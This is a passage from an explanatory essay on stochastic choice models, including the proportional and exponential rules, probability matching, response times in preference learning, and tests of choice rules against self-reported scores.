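| 30 to 10 (tunnel and ferry) | 3 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| 99 to 1 | 99 | 14 to 710 |

The formula treats every choice as independent. If the 100 choices come from ten commuters who each take the same route on ten mornings, the observer has only ten independent observations, split 6 to 4, and the interval for the odds widens to between 0.4 and 5.3.

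The last row of the table is only rough, but it shows why lopsided choices are a poor guide to the strength of a preference. The estimate depends almost entirely on the one person who chose the other option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a related result for the exponential rule when utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. The error in estimating the weights from choices alone grows exponentially as the weights grow.

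When nobody chose an option, it is better to report an upper bound on its utility than a point estimate. If 100 commuters could have crossed by rowing boat and none did, the exponential rule would estimate the boat's utility as minus infinity and the proportional rule as 0. But a boat with a true share of 3% would still go unused in about one such sample in twenty. The boat's share is probably below 3%, so under the exponential rule its utility is at least 3.0/β lower than the bridge's.

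Analysts sometimes avoid infinities by adding a small number to every count, but the answer depends on that number. Adding 0.5 puts the boat 4.8/β below the bridge, while adding 1 puts it 4.1/β below. Chambers and Hayashi instead adopt a condition that ranks all never-chosen options as equal, which would put the rowing boat level with swimming. To learn more, the observer has to offer people a choice between the boat and a less popular option than the bridge. If people choose the boat over the ferry one time in ten, its odds against the ferry are 1:9. The ferry's odds against the bridge are 1:6, so by Luce's axiom the boat's odds against the bridge are 1:54.

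### One person's choices or many people's

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) contrasts models of a single person who wavers with models of a population whose members have firm but differing preferences. In such a population, an observer who infers an option's average value from the share of people choosing it can be badly wrong.

Suppose 100 people score two options. To 67 of them, A is worth 6 and B is worth 5. To the other 33, A is worth 1 and B is worth 10. Everyone picks the option they score higher, so A gets 67% of the choices, and the proportional rule makes it twice as valuable as B. If the scores mean the same thing for everyone, the averages point the other way:

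A: 0.67 × 6 + 0.33 × 1 = 4.35

B: 0.67 × 5 + 0.33 × 10 = 6.65.

Nobody in this example chose at random, so the 67:33 split does not depend on how strongly anyone felt. The 33 who chose B would still choose it if they scored it 2 instead of 10.

Adding noise helps only a little. Suppose the same 100 people follow the exponential rule with β = 1. Those who slightly prefer A choose it 73% of the time, and those who strongly prefer B almost never do. The pooled share of A is then 49%, from which an observer would infer that B is better by 0.04, although the true average difference is 2.3. The estimate is too small because a very strong preference shifts the pooled share hardly any more than a fairly strong one.

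Pooling people's choices can also leave no consistent ranking. Suppose a third of commuters rank three crossings in the order bridge, tunnel, ferry; another third in the order tunnel, ferry, bridge; and the rest in the order ferry, bridge, tunnel. When commuters are offered two crossings at a time, two thirds take the bridge over the tunnel, two thirds take the tunnel over the ferry, and two thirds take the ferry over the bridge. No assignment of utilities fits these choices under any rule in which people choose the higher-utility option more often. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century.

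This matters to developers of language models, who usually pool comparisons from many anonymous judges and fit one reward function to them. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, even with unlimited data, this method produces a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. An option that most people like slightly better can therefore outrank one with higher average utility.

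One remedy is to estimate each person's utilities separately and then average them, but this requires many choices per person, which large datasets rarely contain. It also requires a common unit of utility, which choices alone do not determine. Without a common unit, people who make few mistakes get extra weight in the average.

### When people vary their answers on purpose

Estimating each person's utilities separately depends on asking that person the same question repeatedly. Some people deliberately vary their answers, but both the error model and the costly-information model assume that the variation is a by-product of trying to pick the best option.

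In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries with money prizes. In the first part of the experiment, each of ten pairs came up three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, which the experimenters announced in advance. Only one randomly drawn round from these two parts paid out, so nobody could collect winnings from both lotteries in a pair.

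In the first part, 90% of participants varied their answer to at least one question. When the repeats were announced and came in a row, 71% still did. Nearly all the variation occurred in four "hard" pairs, in which neither lottery was clearly better. In a questionnaire about the repeats in a row, 79% of those who reported varying their answers said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Participants could also pay about five cents, once for each pair, to let a coin decide, and 29% did so at least once.

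People also vary their answers when the stakes are larger and when the choice is not a gamble. When Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one of the hard questions with stakes ten times higher, half of the participants varied their answers. Participants also did so when choosing between sums of money at different dates (34%) and when choosing how to divide money among participants (42%). Agranov and Ortoleva also cite a study of German university admissions, in which applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once, knowing that only one would count. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other.

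Deliberate mixing is a problem for both rules because it conflicts with expected utility, under which a coin toss between A and B is never better than the better of the two. Someone who pays for the toss must be valuing options in another way. Agranov and Ortoleva describe one such model, in which a person has several attitudes to risk and judges each gamble by the most pessimistic of them. If one attitude makes A worth $10 and B worth $4, and another makes A worth $4 and B worth $10, each option alone counts as $4, but a mix of the two is worth more than $4 under either attitude. In this model, a 60% share for A means that the person likes a 60:40 mix best, so the observer cannot convert the share into a ratio or a difference between the utilities of A and B.

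Researchers disagree about how far this undermines ordinary choice data. Agranov and Ortoleva's case against noise assumes that people do not reconsider a question when it is repeated immediately. They acknowledge that a model with new noise at every repeat could also explain their results. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reanalysed the data and found that the options in the "hard" pairs differed in expected value by only 0 to 7.25 tokens, against 15 to 60 in the "easy" pairs. People were inconsistent where the utilities were close, which is what noise around a stable utility would produce.

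Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran a more direct test with 103 participants in Zurich. Each participant chose between the lotteries in 37 pairs four times, with the repeats spread out. Later, for each pair, they chose one of five urns that would give them the first lottery with probability 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. If repeated choices express a preferred mix, the share of times a participant chose the first lottery should match the probability they picked. The experimenters rejected that hypothesis. In another of their experiments, with 221 participants, people took a costly coin flip only 4.5% of the times they could.

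The urn test is good evidence that shares from scattered repeats do not equal the mix a person would choose. It is weaker evidence that nobody was trying to mix, since participants would find it hard to keep count over so many questions. *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, by Adamo and Coricelli, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment while recording mouse movements. In it, 84% of participants varied their answers when the repeats were far apart, and 65% did when the repeats came in a row. When the repeats came in a row, the mouse paths became much straighter after the first answer, as if participants were carrying out a plan. The paths did not straighten in this way when the repeats were far apart, though Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as gradual balancing across trials. However, 24% of participants also varied their answers to distant repeats of questions in which one lottery was plainly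 better. Someone who was hedging would have no reason to do that, so some of the variation must be error.

An observer who wants to estimate utilities should therefore space repeats of the same choice widely and not announce them. People who know they will face the same choice several times in a row are more likely to vary their picks, so how often they pick each option may reflect a taste for variety or caution.

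### What response times add

Even when all the variation is noise, lopsided errors can reverse the inferred ordering of two options. Suppose B is better than A by 1, so A's true advantage is −1. The person overestimates A's advantage by 2 on 60% of occasions and underestimates it by 3 on the other 40%, so the errors average out to zero. A's perceived advantage is therefore +1 on 60% of occasions and −4 on the rest. The person chooses A whenever its perceived advantage is positive, which is 60% of the time, so an observer who applies either rule will wrongly conclude that A is better.

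*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from this difficulty. Without assumptions about the distribution of the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preferences, and the observer cannot test those assumptions separately from the preferences. The paper shows that response times can replace the assumptions, because people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better. In the example, the person perceives A as better by 1 whenever they choose it, and B as better by 4 whenever they choose that. They will therefore choose B more quickly than A, which is a sign that the 60% is misleading.

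The observer can conclude that A has the higher average utility, whatever the shape of the noise, exactly when the person has made at least as many choices of A as of B by every cutoff time. Here neither option meets this condition, because the fastest choices are all for B but A is chosen more often overall, so the observer can draw no conclusion. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person never had to compare. Someone who picks A over C quickly and B over C slowly probably prefers A to B.

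Recent work on preference learning uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology to describe how people decide. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards one option at a speed v, the difference in utility, with random noise added along the way. The person chooses when the evidence reaches +b or −b, so a larger b means a more cautious person. For two options, this produces exactly the exponential rule with β = 2b. The model also predicts the average decision time, b × tanh(bv) ÷ v, which falls as the difference in utility grows.

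Response times are most useful where choices are nearly unanimous. With b = 1, a 99% share corresponds to a utility difference of 2.3 and a 99.9% share to one of 3.5. A hundred choices are hardly enough to distinguish those shares, but the average decision time is about a third shorter at the higher share. Sawarni and colleagues combine choices and times in an estimator, and prove that its error grows far more slowly with the size of the utilities than the error from using choices alone. In a test on pairs of computer-generated images, it recovered the rewards more accurately than the standard method. But the researchers simulated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the test does not show that real people's times are as informative.

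Their method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function, which reintroduces the problem of pooling. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that a model cannot reliably adapt to a new person's rewards from examples of their choices alone, but can when response times are added. Echenique and colleagues show how to use response times to recover the average utility of a mixed group, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice.

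Echenique and colleagues' method would help with the 67 people who slightly prefer A and the 33 who strongly prefer B. In the noisy version of that example, the drift-diffusion model implies that the 33 decide about four times as fast. The method gives each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, positive for A and negative for B. Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weighting function that makes a person's signed weights average exactly to their difference in utility. Averaging over everyone then gives the group's mean difference, here 2.3 in favour of B. The function depends on b, which they estimate from the fastest responses.

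Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The target was the average of separate estimates for each person, and the methods used only anonymous samples. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the target's relative weights of money and delay, the new method reached about 0.998 and the standard one levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is consistent but small, perhaps because the standard method was already close. They also assume that everyone is equally cautious, meaning that everyone has the same β. If some judges are just hasty, the method will wrongly count their speed as evidence of strong feelings.

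## Checking the rule where payoffs are known

Laboratory tasks with stated payoffs are the natural first check on a choice rule, because the experimenter sets the prizes and their probabilities and so knows each option's expected payoff. If a rule cannot predict choice shares from those payoffs, there is little reason to trust it to infer utilities from choice shares.

Even then, the experimenter knows the money at stake, not the utility. A second dollar may add less utility than the first, and participants may also care about being right, staying entertained or treating others fairly. Tasks with only two outcomes, a prize and nothing, at least avoid the problem of diminishing returns. An option that wins the prize with probability p has an expected utility of

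p × U(prize) + (1 − p) × U(nothing).

If the utility of winning nothing is 0, each option's expected utility is proportional to its chance of winning, however much the person values the prize. It is uncertain whether 0 is the right value.

### Probability matching

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have asked people to predict which of two lights will come on next. Suppose the green light comes on in a random 70% of trials and the red light in the rest, and each correct prediction earns a small sum. The proportional rule implies that people will predict green 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 70% of the time. Koehler and James (2014) report in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* that people in the first experiments tended to predict each light as often as it came on, as the proportional rule implies. Psychologists call this *probability matching*.

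Matching earns less money than always predicting the more common light. A matcher is right when the prediction and the light are both green (0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of trials) or both red (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), a total of 58%. A maximiser, who predicts green every time, is right 70% of the time. Matching therefore looks like evidence against the idea that people maximise expected utility, although Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist’s Perspective on Probability Matching*, noted conflicting views about what "probability matching" meant and whether the data were valid.

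A 70% share at 70:30 odds fits the exponential rule as well as the proportional one. With the prize's utility set to 1, the exponential rule gives 70% if β is 2.12. With the same β, it predicts 60% at odds of 60:40 and 78% at 80:20, while the proportional rule predicts 60% and 80%. An experimenter would therefore need a great many trials to tell the rules apart.

Changing the size of the prize distinguishes the two rules better. A bigger prize multiplies both expected utilities by the same number, so the share stays at 70% under the proportional rule. Under the exponential rule, doubling the prize's utility raises the share to 84%. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) gave participants large financial incentives, regular feedback and extensive training. Many participants ended up maximising, and all three measures contributed.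 The effect of incentives counts against the proportional rule and fits the exponential one. The effects of feedback and training fit the exponential rule only if β rises with practice.

Practice takes a long time to work, though. Koehler and James report that in Shanks and colleagues' 300-trial experiment, only 6 of 16 people ever predicted the more likely outcome 50 times in a row, compared with 8 of 12 in the 1,800-trial experiment. After every 50 trials, participants saw how much better they could have done with the best strategy.

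A defender of the proportional rule could explain shares above 70% by moving the zero of the utility scale. If a right guess has a utility of 1 and a wrong guess is unpleasant, with a utility of −0.29, the rule predicts a share of 86%. If the wrong guess has a utility of −3/7, the rule predicts 100%. When the zero can be chosen freely, the rule fits any share from matching to maximising, so an experiment with one pair of odds and one prize can't refute it.

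An experiment in *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) is harder to explain. Participants guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear, and one picture came up 70% of the time. A right guess always earned two virtual dollars, while a wrong guess earned nothing in some versions of the game and one virtual dollar in others. Paying for wrong guesses brings the expected payoffs closer together: guessing the more common picture earns 1.7 virtual dollars on average instead of 1.4, and guessing the other earns 1.3 instead of 0.6. The proportional rule therefore predicts that participants will choose the more common picture 57% of the time instead of 70%. The exponential rule, with β set to give 70% when wrong guesses earn nothing, predicts 60%.

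The share was higher when wrong guesses paid, but both rules predict that it would be lower. The proportional rule cannot fit this result unless its zero differs between the versions, and the exponential rule cannot fit it with any fixed β. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the analysis covered 75 people, the one-sided p-value was 0.022, and the difference did not appear among the minority who said they had no strategy.

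The median participant guessed right 64.5% of the time, the accuracy expected from choosing the likelier picture on about 86% of trials. That share falls between matching and maximising, which psychologists call "overmatching". Participants differed widely, with some picking one star almost from the start while others kept switching.

### Same odds, different shares

If choice shares depended only on expected utilities, they should not change when the same odds are presented differently. Koehler and James describe several experiments in which the shares did change. In one, participants made ten predictions, and in each, one outcome had a 70% chance. Some participants faced the same game ten times, such as rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces. Others faced ten different games, such as spinning a wheel or drawing a ball. With the repeated game, 38% of participants matched exactly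 and 44% maximised, compared with 3% and 70% with the ten different games.

Koehler and James explain this by what people think about when they make their predictions. Someone who thinks about ten rolls of the die expects seven greens and three reds, and then predicts them in the same proportions. People playing ten separate games aren't prompted to think this way, so they pick the more likely outcome each time. On this account, the 70% reflects how often the person expects green to come up, not how much they value predicting green.

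In another experiment, over 40% of the participants who matched said that a maximiser would expect to earn more. Participants guessed which cup in each of ten pairs hid a dollar coin, knowing that the experimenters had used a die with seven faces of one colour and three of the other. Before learning the results, they compared two imaginary players, a matcher and a maximiser. Other participants compared the two strategies before making their own guesses, and they matched less and maximised more than a control group.

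Studying statistics does not reliably stop people from spreading their choices when one option is best. Rubinstein (2002) found that economics students who had taken a statistics course still spread their choices over lotteries with known odds. In one of these tasks, the experimenter draws five cards at random from a deck with 36 green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 red cards, and the participant guesses the colour of each. Guessing green five times is best. When Kogler and Kühberger presented the task as a lottery, 15% of participants did so. The share was 43% when they presented it as a test of statistical competence and asked people to reconsider their answers. In Lo and colleagues' experiment, people who had taken classes in probability or statistics switched between the pictures more than others, perhaps because they were trying to beat the game.

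The number of options also affects how often people choose the best one. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, asked people to pick one of two or three shapes. The best shape was rewarded on 70% of trials. The other was rewarded on 30% when there were two shapes, and the others on 15% each when there were three. The proportional rule predicts that people will choose the best shape 70% of the time in both cases. The exponential rule, with β still at 2.12, predicts 70% with two shapes and 62% with three, because there are more alternatives to the best shape. But people chose the best shape more often when there were three. By the last 60 of 240 trials, 5 of 20 people were maximising with two shapes and 12 of 20 with three. In a repeat with twice as many trials, the figures were 13 of 39 and 26 of 39.

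Saldana and colleagues then removed the financial reason to maximise. After a wrong choice, the screen showed the right shape, and participants received the reward once they selected it. Every strategy now earned the same amount, so if money were all that counted, both rules would predict equal shares. But people behaved much as before, perhaps because they cared about being right or about avoiding an extra click. Guinea baboons playing for food reacted differently. They came to choose the best shape more than 95% of the time when a mistake meant losing a reward. When they could make mistakes without losing it, only 2 of 13 kept choosing the best shape that often, and most came to favour one position on the screen.

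### Settings in which matching makes sense

A maximiser does best only if the sequence is random. Suppose green and red lights follow a fixed pattern of twelve, eight of them green. Someone who has learned the pattern predicts green two thirds of the time and is right every time. A matcher facing a random sequence with the same odds also predicts green two thirds of the time, but is right only 5/9 of the time (56%). An observer who sees only the choice shares can't tell these two people apart.

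In an experiment with a die of known colours, group discussion almost eliminated matching. A later study, *Maximizing as satisficing* by Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, compared 81 people working alone with 27 groups of three on random and patterned sequences. On the random sequence, the groups chose the likelier outcome as often as the best of three individuals did. But when the sequence had a repeating pattern of twelve, 26% of the groups missed it because they had settled on always predicting the likelier outcome. Some groups had concluded that a pattern would be too hard to find and that maximising was good enough.

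These results show that looking for patterns can help, but not that people match because they are looking for patterns. Koehler and James told some participants only the totals from 40 draws of coloured marbles, and asked some participants only how many of the next 20 draws they wanted to bet on each colour. People without any sequence to study or predict matched as much as the others. Wolford and colleagues reported that people matched less when a memory task kept them busy, which suggested that matching took effort, as pattern search would. Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, repeated that experiment with more than five times as many participants and found no significant effect.

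A much simpler habit also produces matching. Someone who always predicts whichever light came on last will predict green 70% of the time, without estimating what a prediction is worth. This habit works well when conditions change slowly, because the latest outcome is a good guide to the next. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching mainly to people's tendencies to try different options and give extra weight to recent outcomes.

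Lo and colleagues test an evolutionary explanation that Brennan and Lo had proposed. Imagine a species whose members inherit a probability f of choosing action a over action b. In 70% of generations, everyone who chooses a has three offspring and everyone who chooses b has none. In the other 30%, the results are reversed. The population is multiplied by 3f in the first kind of generation and by 3(1 − f) in the second, so its long-run growth rate is

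0.7 × ln(3f) + 0.3 × ln(3(1 − f)).

A line's long-run growth is highest when 0.7 ÷ f = 0.3 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the fraction of choices that go to a. This gives f = 0.7, so matching does best. Always choosing a gives each individual more offspring on average, but everyone in a generation faces the same conditions, so the first bad generation wipes out any line that always chooses a.

If the wrong action still leaves one offspring and the right one leaves two, the factors become 1 + f and 2 − f. Growth then rises until f = 1, so individuals should always choose a. This is why the model predicts that people will maximise more when wrong guesses pay. Participants did maximise more in that case, but their behaviour did not exactly match the model in either version. Saldana and colleagues object that laboratory tasks lack the population-wide risk on which the model depends, and that the model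 doesn't explain why young children and other primates tend to maximise.

### Herrnstein's matching law

Lo and colleagues use "the matching law" as another name for probability matching, but Herrnstein's law concerns the rewards a chooser actually collects:

share of choices given to a = rewards obtained from a ÷ rewards obtained from all options.

Probability matching breaks this law. In 100 trials with the lights, a matcher collects 49 rewards from predicting green and 9 from predicting red. Green accounts for 84% of the rewards but only 70% of the predictions.

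The law implies exclusive choice whenever each response has its own fixed chance of reward, an arrangement psychologists call a ratio schedule. Suppose one lever gives a reward on average once in 10 presses and another once in 20. If an animal uses both, the law requires the rewards per press to be equal. But these rates stay at 1/10 and 1/20 however the animal divides its time, so it can satisfy the law only by using a single lever. An animal that keeps shifting towards the better return will end up using only the first. Predicting the lights is a task of this type, so Herrnstein's law implies that people should predict green every time.

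Subjects divide their choices between options when rewards become available over time and wait to be collected, as on an interval schedule. Suppose one key makes food available to a pigeon about 30 times an hour and another about 10 times. A pigeon that checks both keys often enough collects nearly all the food, whichever key it pecks more. The matching law then predicts that 75% of pecks will go to the first key, at which point both keys yield the same average amount of food per peck.

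Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, studied a family of schedules in which collecting a reward takes both time and responses. He showed that for this family, the matching law and reward maximisation predict the same behaviour if and only if their predictions satisfy Luce's choice axiom. Choice shares that fit the axiom could therefore come from an animal that maximises its reward or from a chooser who makes random mistakes.

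### Games with known payoffs

In a game, a person's payoff also depends on what someone else does. The largest test of this kind is by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They recruited 4,900 people in the United States, and the 4,673 who finished each played 20 games against different opponents, for a total of 93,460 decisions across 2,416 distinct games. In every game, one player chose between two rows and the other between two columns, for payoffs of 1 to 50 points. Each person received a bonus of one cent per point from one randomly selected game. Participants learned no results until the end, so they could not improve by trial and error.

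One of the paper's sample games shows why expected utility is harder to calculate here. Row A gives the player 17 points if the opponent chooses the first column and 30 if the opponent chooses the second. Row B gives 34 or 15, respectively. A player who thinks both columns are equally likely expects 23.5 points from A and 24.5 from B. But the first column is never worse for the opponent than the second, and is sometimes better. A player who notices this will expect the opponent to choose it, which makes A worth 17 and B worth 34.

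In game theory, a "level-1" player believes their opponent chooses at random, and a "level-2" player believes their opponent is level-1. Zhu and colleagues combined these beliefs with the exponential rule, which game theorists call *quantal response*. They also allowed for risk aversion by letting each extra point add less utility than the last.

They scored each model by its *completeness*, a scale on which predicting equal shares counts as 0% and a neural network trained on the same choices counts as 100%. The figures in Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which has the same title, show how this works. The mean squared error was 0.0875 for random choice, 0.0073 for the network, and 0.0218 for a level-1 model with noise and risk aversion. The level-1 model therefore makes

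(0.0875 − 0.0218) ÷ (0.0875 − 0.0073) = 82%

of the network's improvement. A second measure of fit gives the same figure, and the researchers average the two. The network is a demanding standard. With about 39 decisions per game, sampling error alone accounts for more than half of its remaining error.

| Model | β the same in every game | β varies with the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% (no β) | – |
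| Level-1, noise, risk aversion | 82% | 91% |
| Level-2, noise, beliefs about the opponent's noise, risk aversion | 86% | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, otherwise as above | – | 97% |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. The preprint gives its completeness as 24% instead of 22%. Both figures flatter it, because its squared error of 0.1625 was worse than that of random choice. The equilibrium mostly predicts unanimous choices, so it makes large errors wherever people disagree. (The preprint therefore scored it only on the second measure.)

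The high scores in the first column support the ordering claim and show that a single exponential function predicts much of the variation in shares. The improvement in the second column is a problem for inverting that function to infer utilities from shares. In the best-fitting models, a neural network assigns each game its own β. A second network sets players' beliefs about how noisy their opponents are in each game, and in the last row a third sets the mixture of levels.

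Zhu and colleagues found that β was lower in games that were harder to work out. A game was harder if the player had to weigh an option's advantage in one column against its disadvantage in the other. They measured this by averaging the sizes of the two options' payoff differences in each column, then subtracting the difference between the options' average payoffs. In the example game, the player's payoffs differ by 17 points in one column and 15 in the other, while the averages differ by 1, so the score is 16 − 1 = 15. If A always gave 24 points and B always gave 25, the averages would still differ by 1 but the score would be 0. Games were also harder if they needed more steps of reasoning, if payoffs varied more, or if no equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff.

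The researchers combined such features into an index of complexity. In complex games, the share of players choosing each option varied much less with differences in expected utility. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people. Players also took longer over complex games and were less sure they had chosen well, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

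An observer who overlooks the lower β will underestimate differences in utility, as with the hurried commuters. Halving β turns a 90:10 split into 75:25, so the ratio inferred under the proportional rule falls from 9 to 3.

The curve could also be flatter for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues plotted shares against expected utility by assuming that every player was level-1. If people in complex games hold more varied beliefs, the calculated utilities will be less accurate, and that alone would weaken the relationship. A neural network that sets β can also compensate for other faults in the model. The complexity index accounts for only about a third of the variation in β, and one of its largest components is the gap between the highest payoffs available to the player and to the opponent. The models assume that players care only about their own points, so some of what looks like noise may be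 a concern for fairness.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the proportional rule, but their data give reasons to doubt it. Random choice had a squared error of 0.0875, so shares typically lay about 30 percentage points from an even split. The proportional rule predicts a split of 80:20 only when one row pays four times as much as the other on average, which is uncommon when the payoffs in both rows come from the same range. The zero point is also arbitrary here. Participants received $2 for taking part, equivalent to 200 points, and if they counted it, a choice between 40 and 10 points became a choice between 240 and 210. The predicted share of the better row would drop from 80% to 53%.

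Complexity may also help explain why choice shares followed earnings in only one of the ferry experiments by Tchernichovski and colleagues. Players in that experiment made one small decision after every ride, while players choosing between whole sets of rules had to work out the consequences from many turns. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Choices between gambles

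Gambles with stated odds don't require guessing what an opponent will do, but a single β does not seem to be enough there either. Zhu and colleagues cite a large study of risky choice by Peterson and others (*Science*, 2021) as evidence that the parameters of behavioural models change with the problem. They also drew on it for the idea that the scale and variance of payoffs make a choice harder.

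Gambles allow a direct test of the proportional rule. Suppose 80% of people choose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40. The rule cannot produce this result if winning nothing has a utility of 0. Since $40 has at least as much utility as $30, the gamble has at least 0.8 times the expected utility of the sure amount, so the sure amount's share can be at most 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 56%. A sufficiently negative utility for winning nothing would raise the share to 80%. But if both chances of winning are then divided by four, giving a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, both options have negative expected utility, which the rule can't handle.

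The exponential rule can fit both choices. With U(nothing) at 0, dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. The odds in favour of the $30 option then fall from 4 to about 1.41 (the fourth root of 4), and its share of choices falls from 80% to 59%.

Maurice Allais, a French economist, made comparisons of this type famous as a test of expected utility. The $30 option's share falls to 59% here even though everyone values gambles by their expected utility, because people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Such a fall can look like evidence against the theory, under which anyone who prefers the sure $30 must also prefer the 25% chance of $30. The 2026 paper *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* examines how weakly such pairs of choice frequencies test the theory. If people's utilities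 vary and they make no mistakes, as in random expected utility, the share should stay at 80%, because anyone who prefers the $30 option in the first choice also prefers it in the second. A share clearly below 50% in the second choice would contradict both accounts.

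## Designing a test against people's own scores

The simplest way to find out how much an outcome is worth to someone is to ask them. If people score the possible outcomes of their options, the observer can predict choice shares from the scores and check whether people choose that way. The test has six steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each strategy, including those the chooser has never experienced.
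2. Ask the chooser how likely each outcome is. People act on their own beliefs, so these matter more here than the true probabilities.
3. Ask the chooser to score every outcome on the same scale.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results for each strategy. This gives the strategy's expected reported score.
5. Use some of the person's choices to estimate anything the rule leaves open, such as β in the exponential rule.
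6. Predict the shares for the person's other choices and compare them with what the person did.

The choices in the last two steps should come from different sets of options. Otherwise, a rule can succeed just by predicting that people will keep choosing as they did before.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each morning, a freelance translator picks one of three jobs. A rush job (A) has a 70% chance of going well, which the translator scores 8 out of 10, and a 30% chance of going badly, which scores 2. A routine job (B) is always a 5. A competition entry (C) has a 20% chance of winning, which scores 9, and otherwise scores 1. The expected reported scores are

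A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

B: 5.0

C: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

The scores add up to 13.8, so the proportional rule predicts 6.2 ÷ 13.8 = 45% for A, and 36% and 19% for the others. The exponential rule needs a value for β. Suppose that on mornings when only A and C were available, the translator chose A 90% of the time. The odds are then 9:1 for a score difference of 3.6, so β = ln 9 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.6.

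Now suppose that on 100 other mornings, with all three jobs available, the translator chooses A 70 times, B 22 times and C 8 times.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, scale from 0 to 10 | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| Proportional rule, scale from 1 to 11 | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Exponential rule with β = 0.6, either scale | 62% | 30% | 7% |
| Observed share | 70% | 22% | 8% |

The shares are in the same order as the scores but are far from proportional to them. If the translator followed the proportional rule and the choices were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 samples of 100 choices would miss the rule's predictions by this much. The exponential rule comes closer but is not exact. Under that rule, about one sample in five would have misses this large, so 100 choices are too few to reject it. A thousand choices in the same proportions would be enough to reject it.

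The second row of the table shows that renumbering the scale to run from 1 to 11 changes the proportional rule's prediction, so anyone testing that rule needs a zero they can justify before seeing the choices. The bottom of the scale is a weak candidate because it only marks the worst answer available. An outcome that the translator finds neither good nor bad is a better candidate. But if that outcome scores 5, then C is worth −2.4, and the rule does not work with negative values.

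In this example, the rule fails wherever the zero is placed. Odds of 70:22 between A and B would require a zero at 4.45 on the original scale, which would make C's score negative. Odds of 22:8 between B and C would require a zero at 1.23.

### Which statistic tests which claim

The observer can test the ordering claim with a rank correlation, which compares two rankings. It equals 1 when they match, as they do here, and −1 when one reverses the other. But three options would match the predicted order by chance one time in six, so a convincing test needs more options or more choice sets.

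Testing the fixed-function claim requires fitting a curve. To test the exponential rule, the observer plots the logarithm of the odds between two options against the difference in their expected scores. If the rule holds, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope β. For A and B, ln(70 ÷ 22) = 1.16 and the scores differ by 1.2, so the slope is 0.96. For B and C, ln(22 ÷ 8) = 1.01 and the scores differ by 2.4, so the slope is 0.42. If more data confirmed this mismatch, the observer could try other rising curves, but the claim holds only if one curve also predicts choices from new sets of options.

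If the proportional claim is true, each option's share should equal its expected score divided by the sum of the expected scores in its choice set. When the observer plots the shares against these ratios, the points should lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. A quicker check within one choice set is to divide each share by the option's expected score, which should give the same number for every option. For the translator, the results differ (11.3, 4.4 and 3.1).

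An ordinary correlation coefficient is the wrong statistic for this claim because it only measures how close the points are to some straight line, wherever that line crosses the axis. The correlation of 0.88 between the translator's scores and shares therefore isn't strong evidence for the claim. A rule can also predict much better than guessing and still be wrong. Compared with predicting equal shares for all three jobs, the proportional rule removes 55% of the squared error, while the exponential rule removes 94%.

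### What the numbers on a scale mean

Averaging scores assumes that the steps between them are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this assumption for a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to place the points of the scale along a line, as far apart as they had meant them when answering. About 36% of those who passed the researchers' checks chose exactly equal steps. The average unevenness was about 0.17, on a measure where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole range.

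Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, and few people were far above the average. But on an 11-point scale, a value of 0.17 means the standard deviation of the steps is about half the average step. That is enough to matter for the translator. Suppose each step below 5 is worth 1.5 points and each step above 5 is worth 0.5, which gives a value of 0.17. The expected scores are then 7.2 for job A and 7.5 for job B, which reverses their order.

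A smaller distortion in the other direction would make the exponential rule fit. If each step below 5 is worth 0.8 and each step above it is worth 1.2, the expected scores are 5.8, 4.0 and 2.4, and the rule with β = 0.64 reproduces the observed 70%, 22% and 8%. The proportional rule still fails, predicting 48%, 33% and 20%. The exponential rule's original error could therefore come from the rule or from the scale, and we can't tell which from the shares alone.

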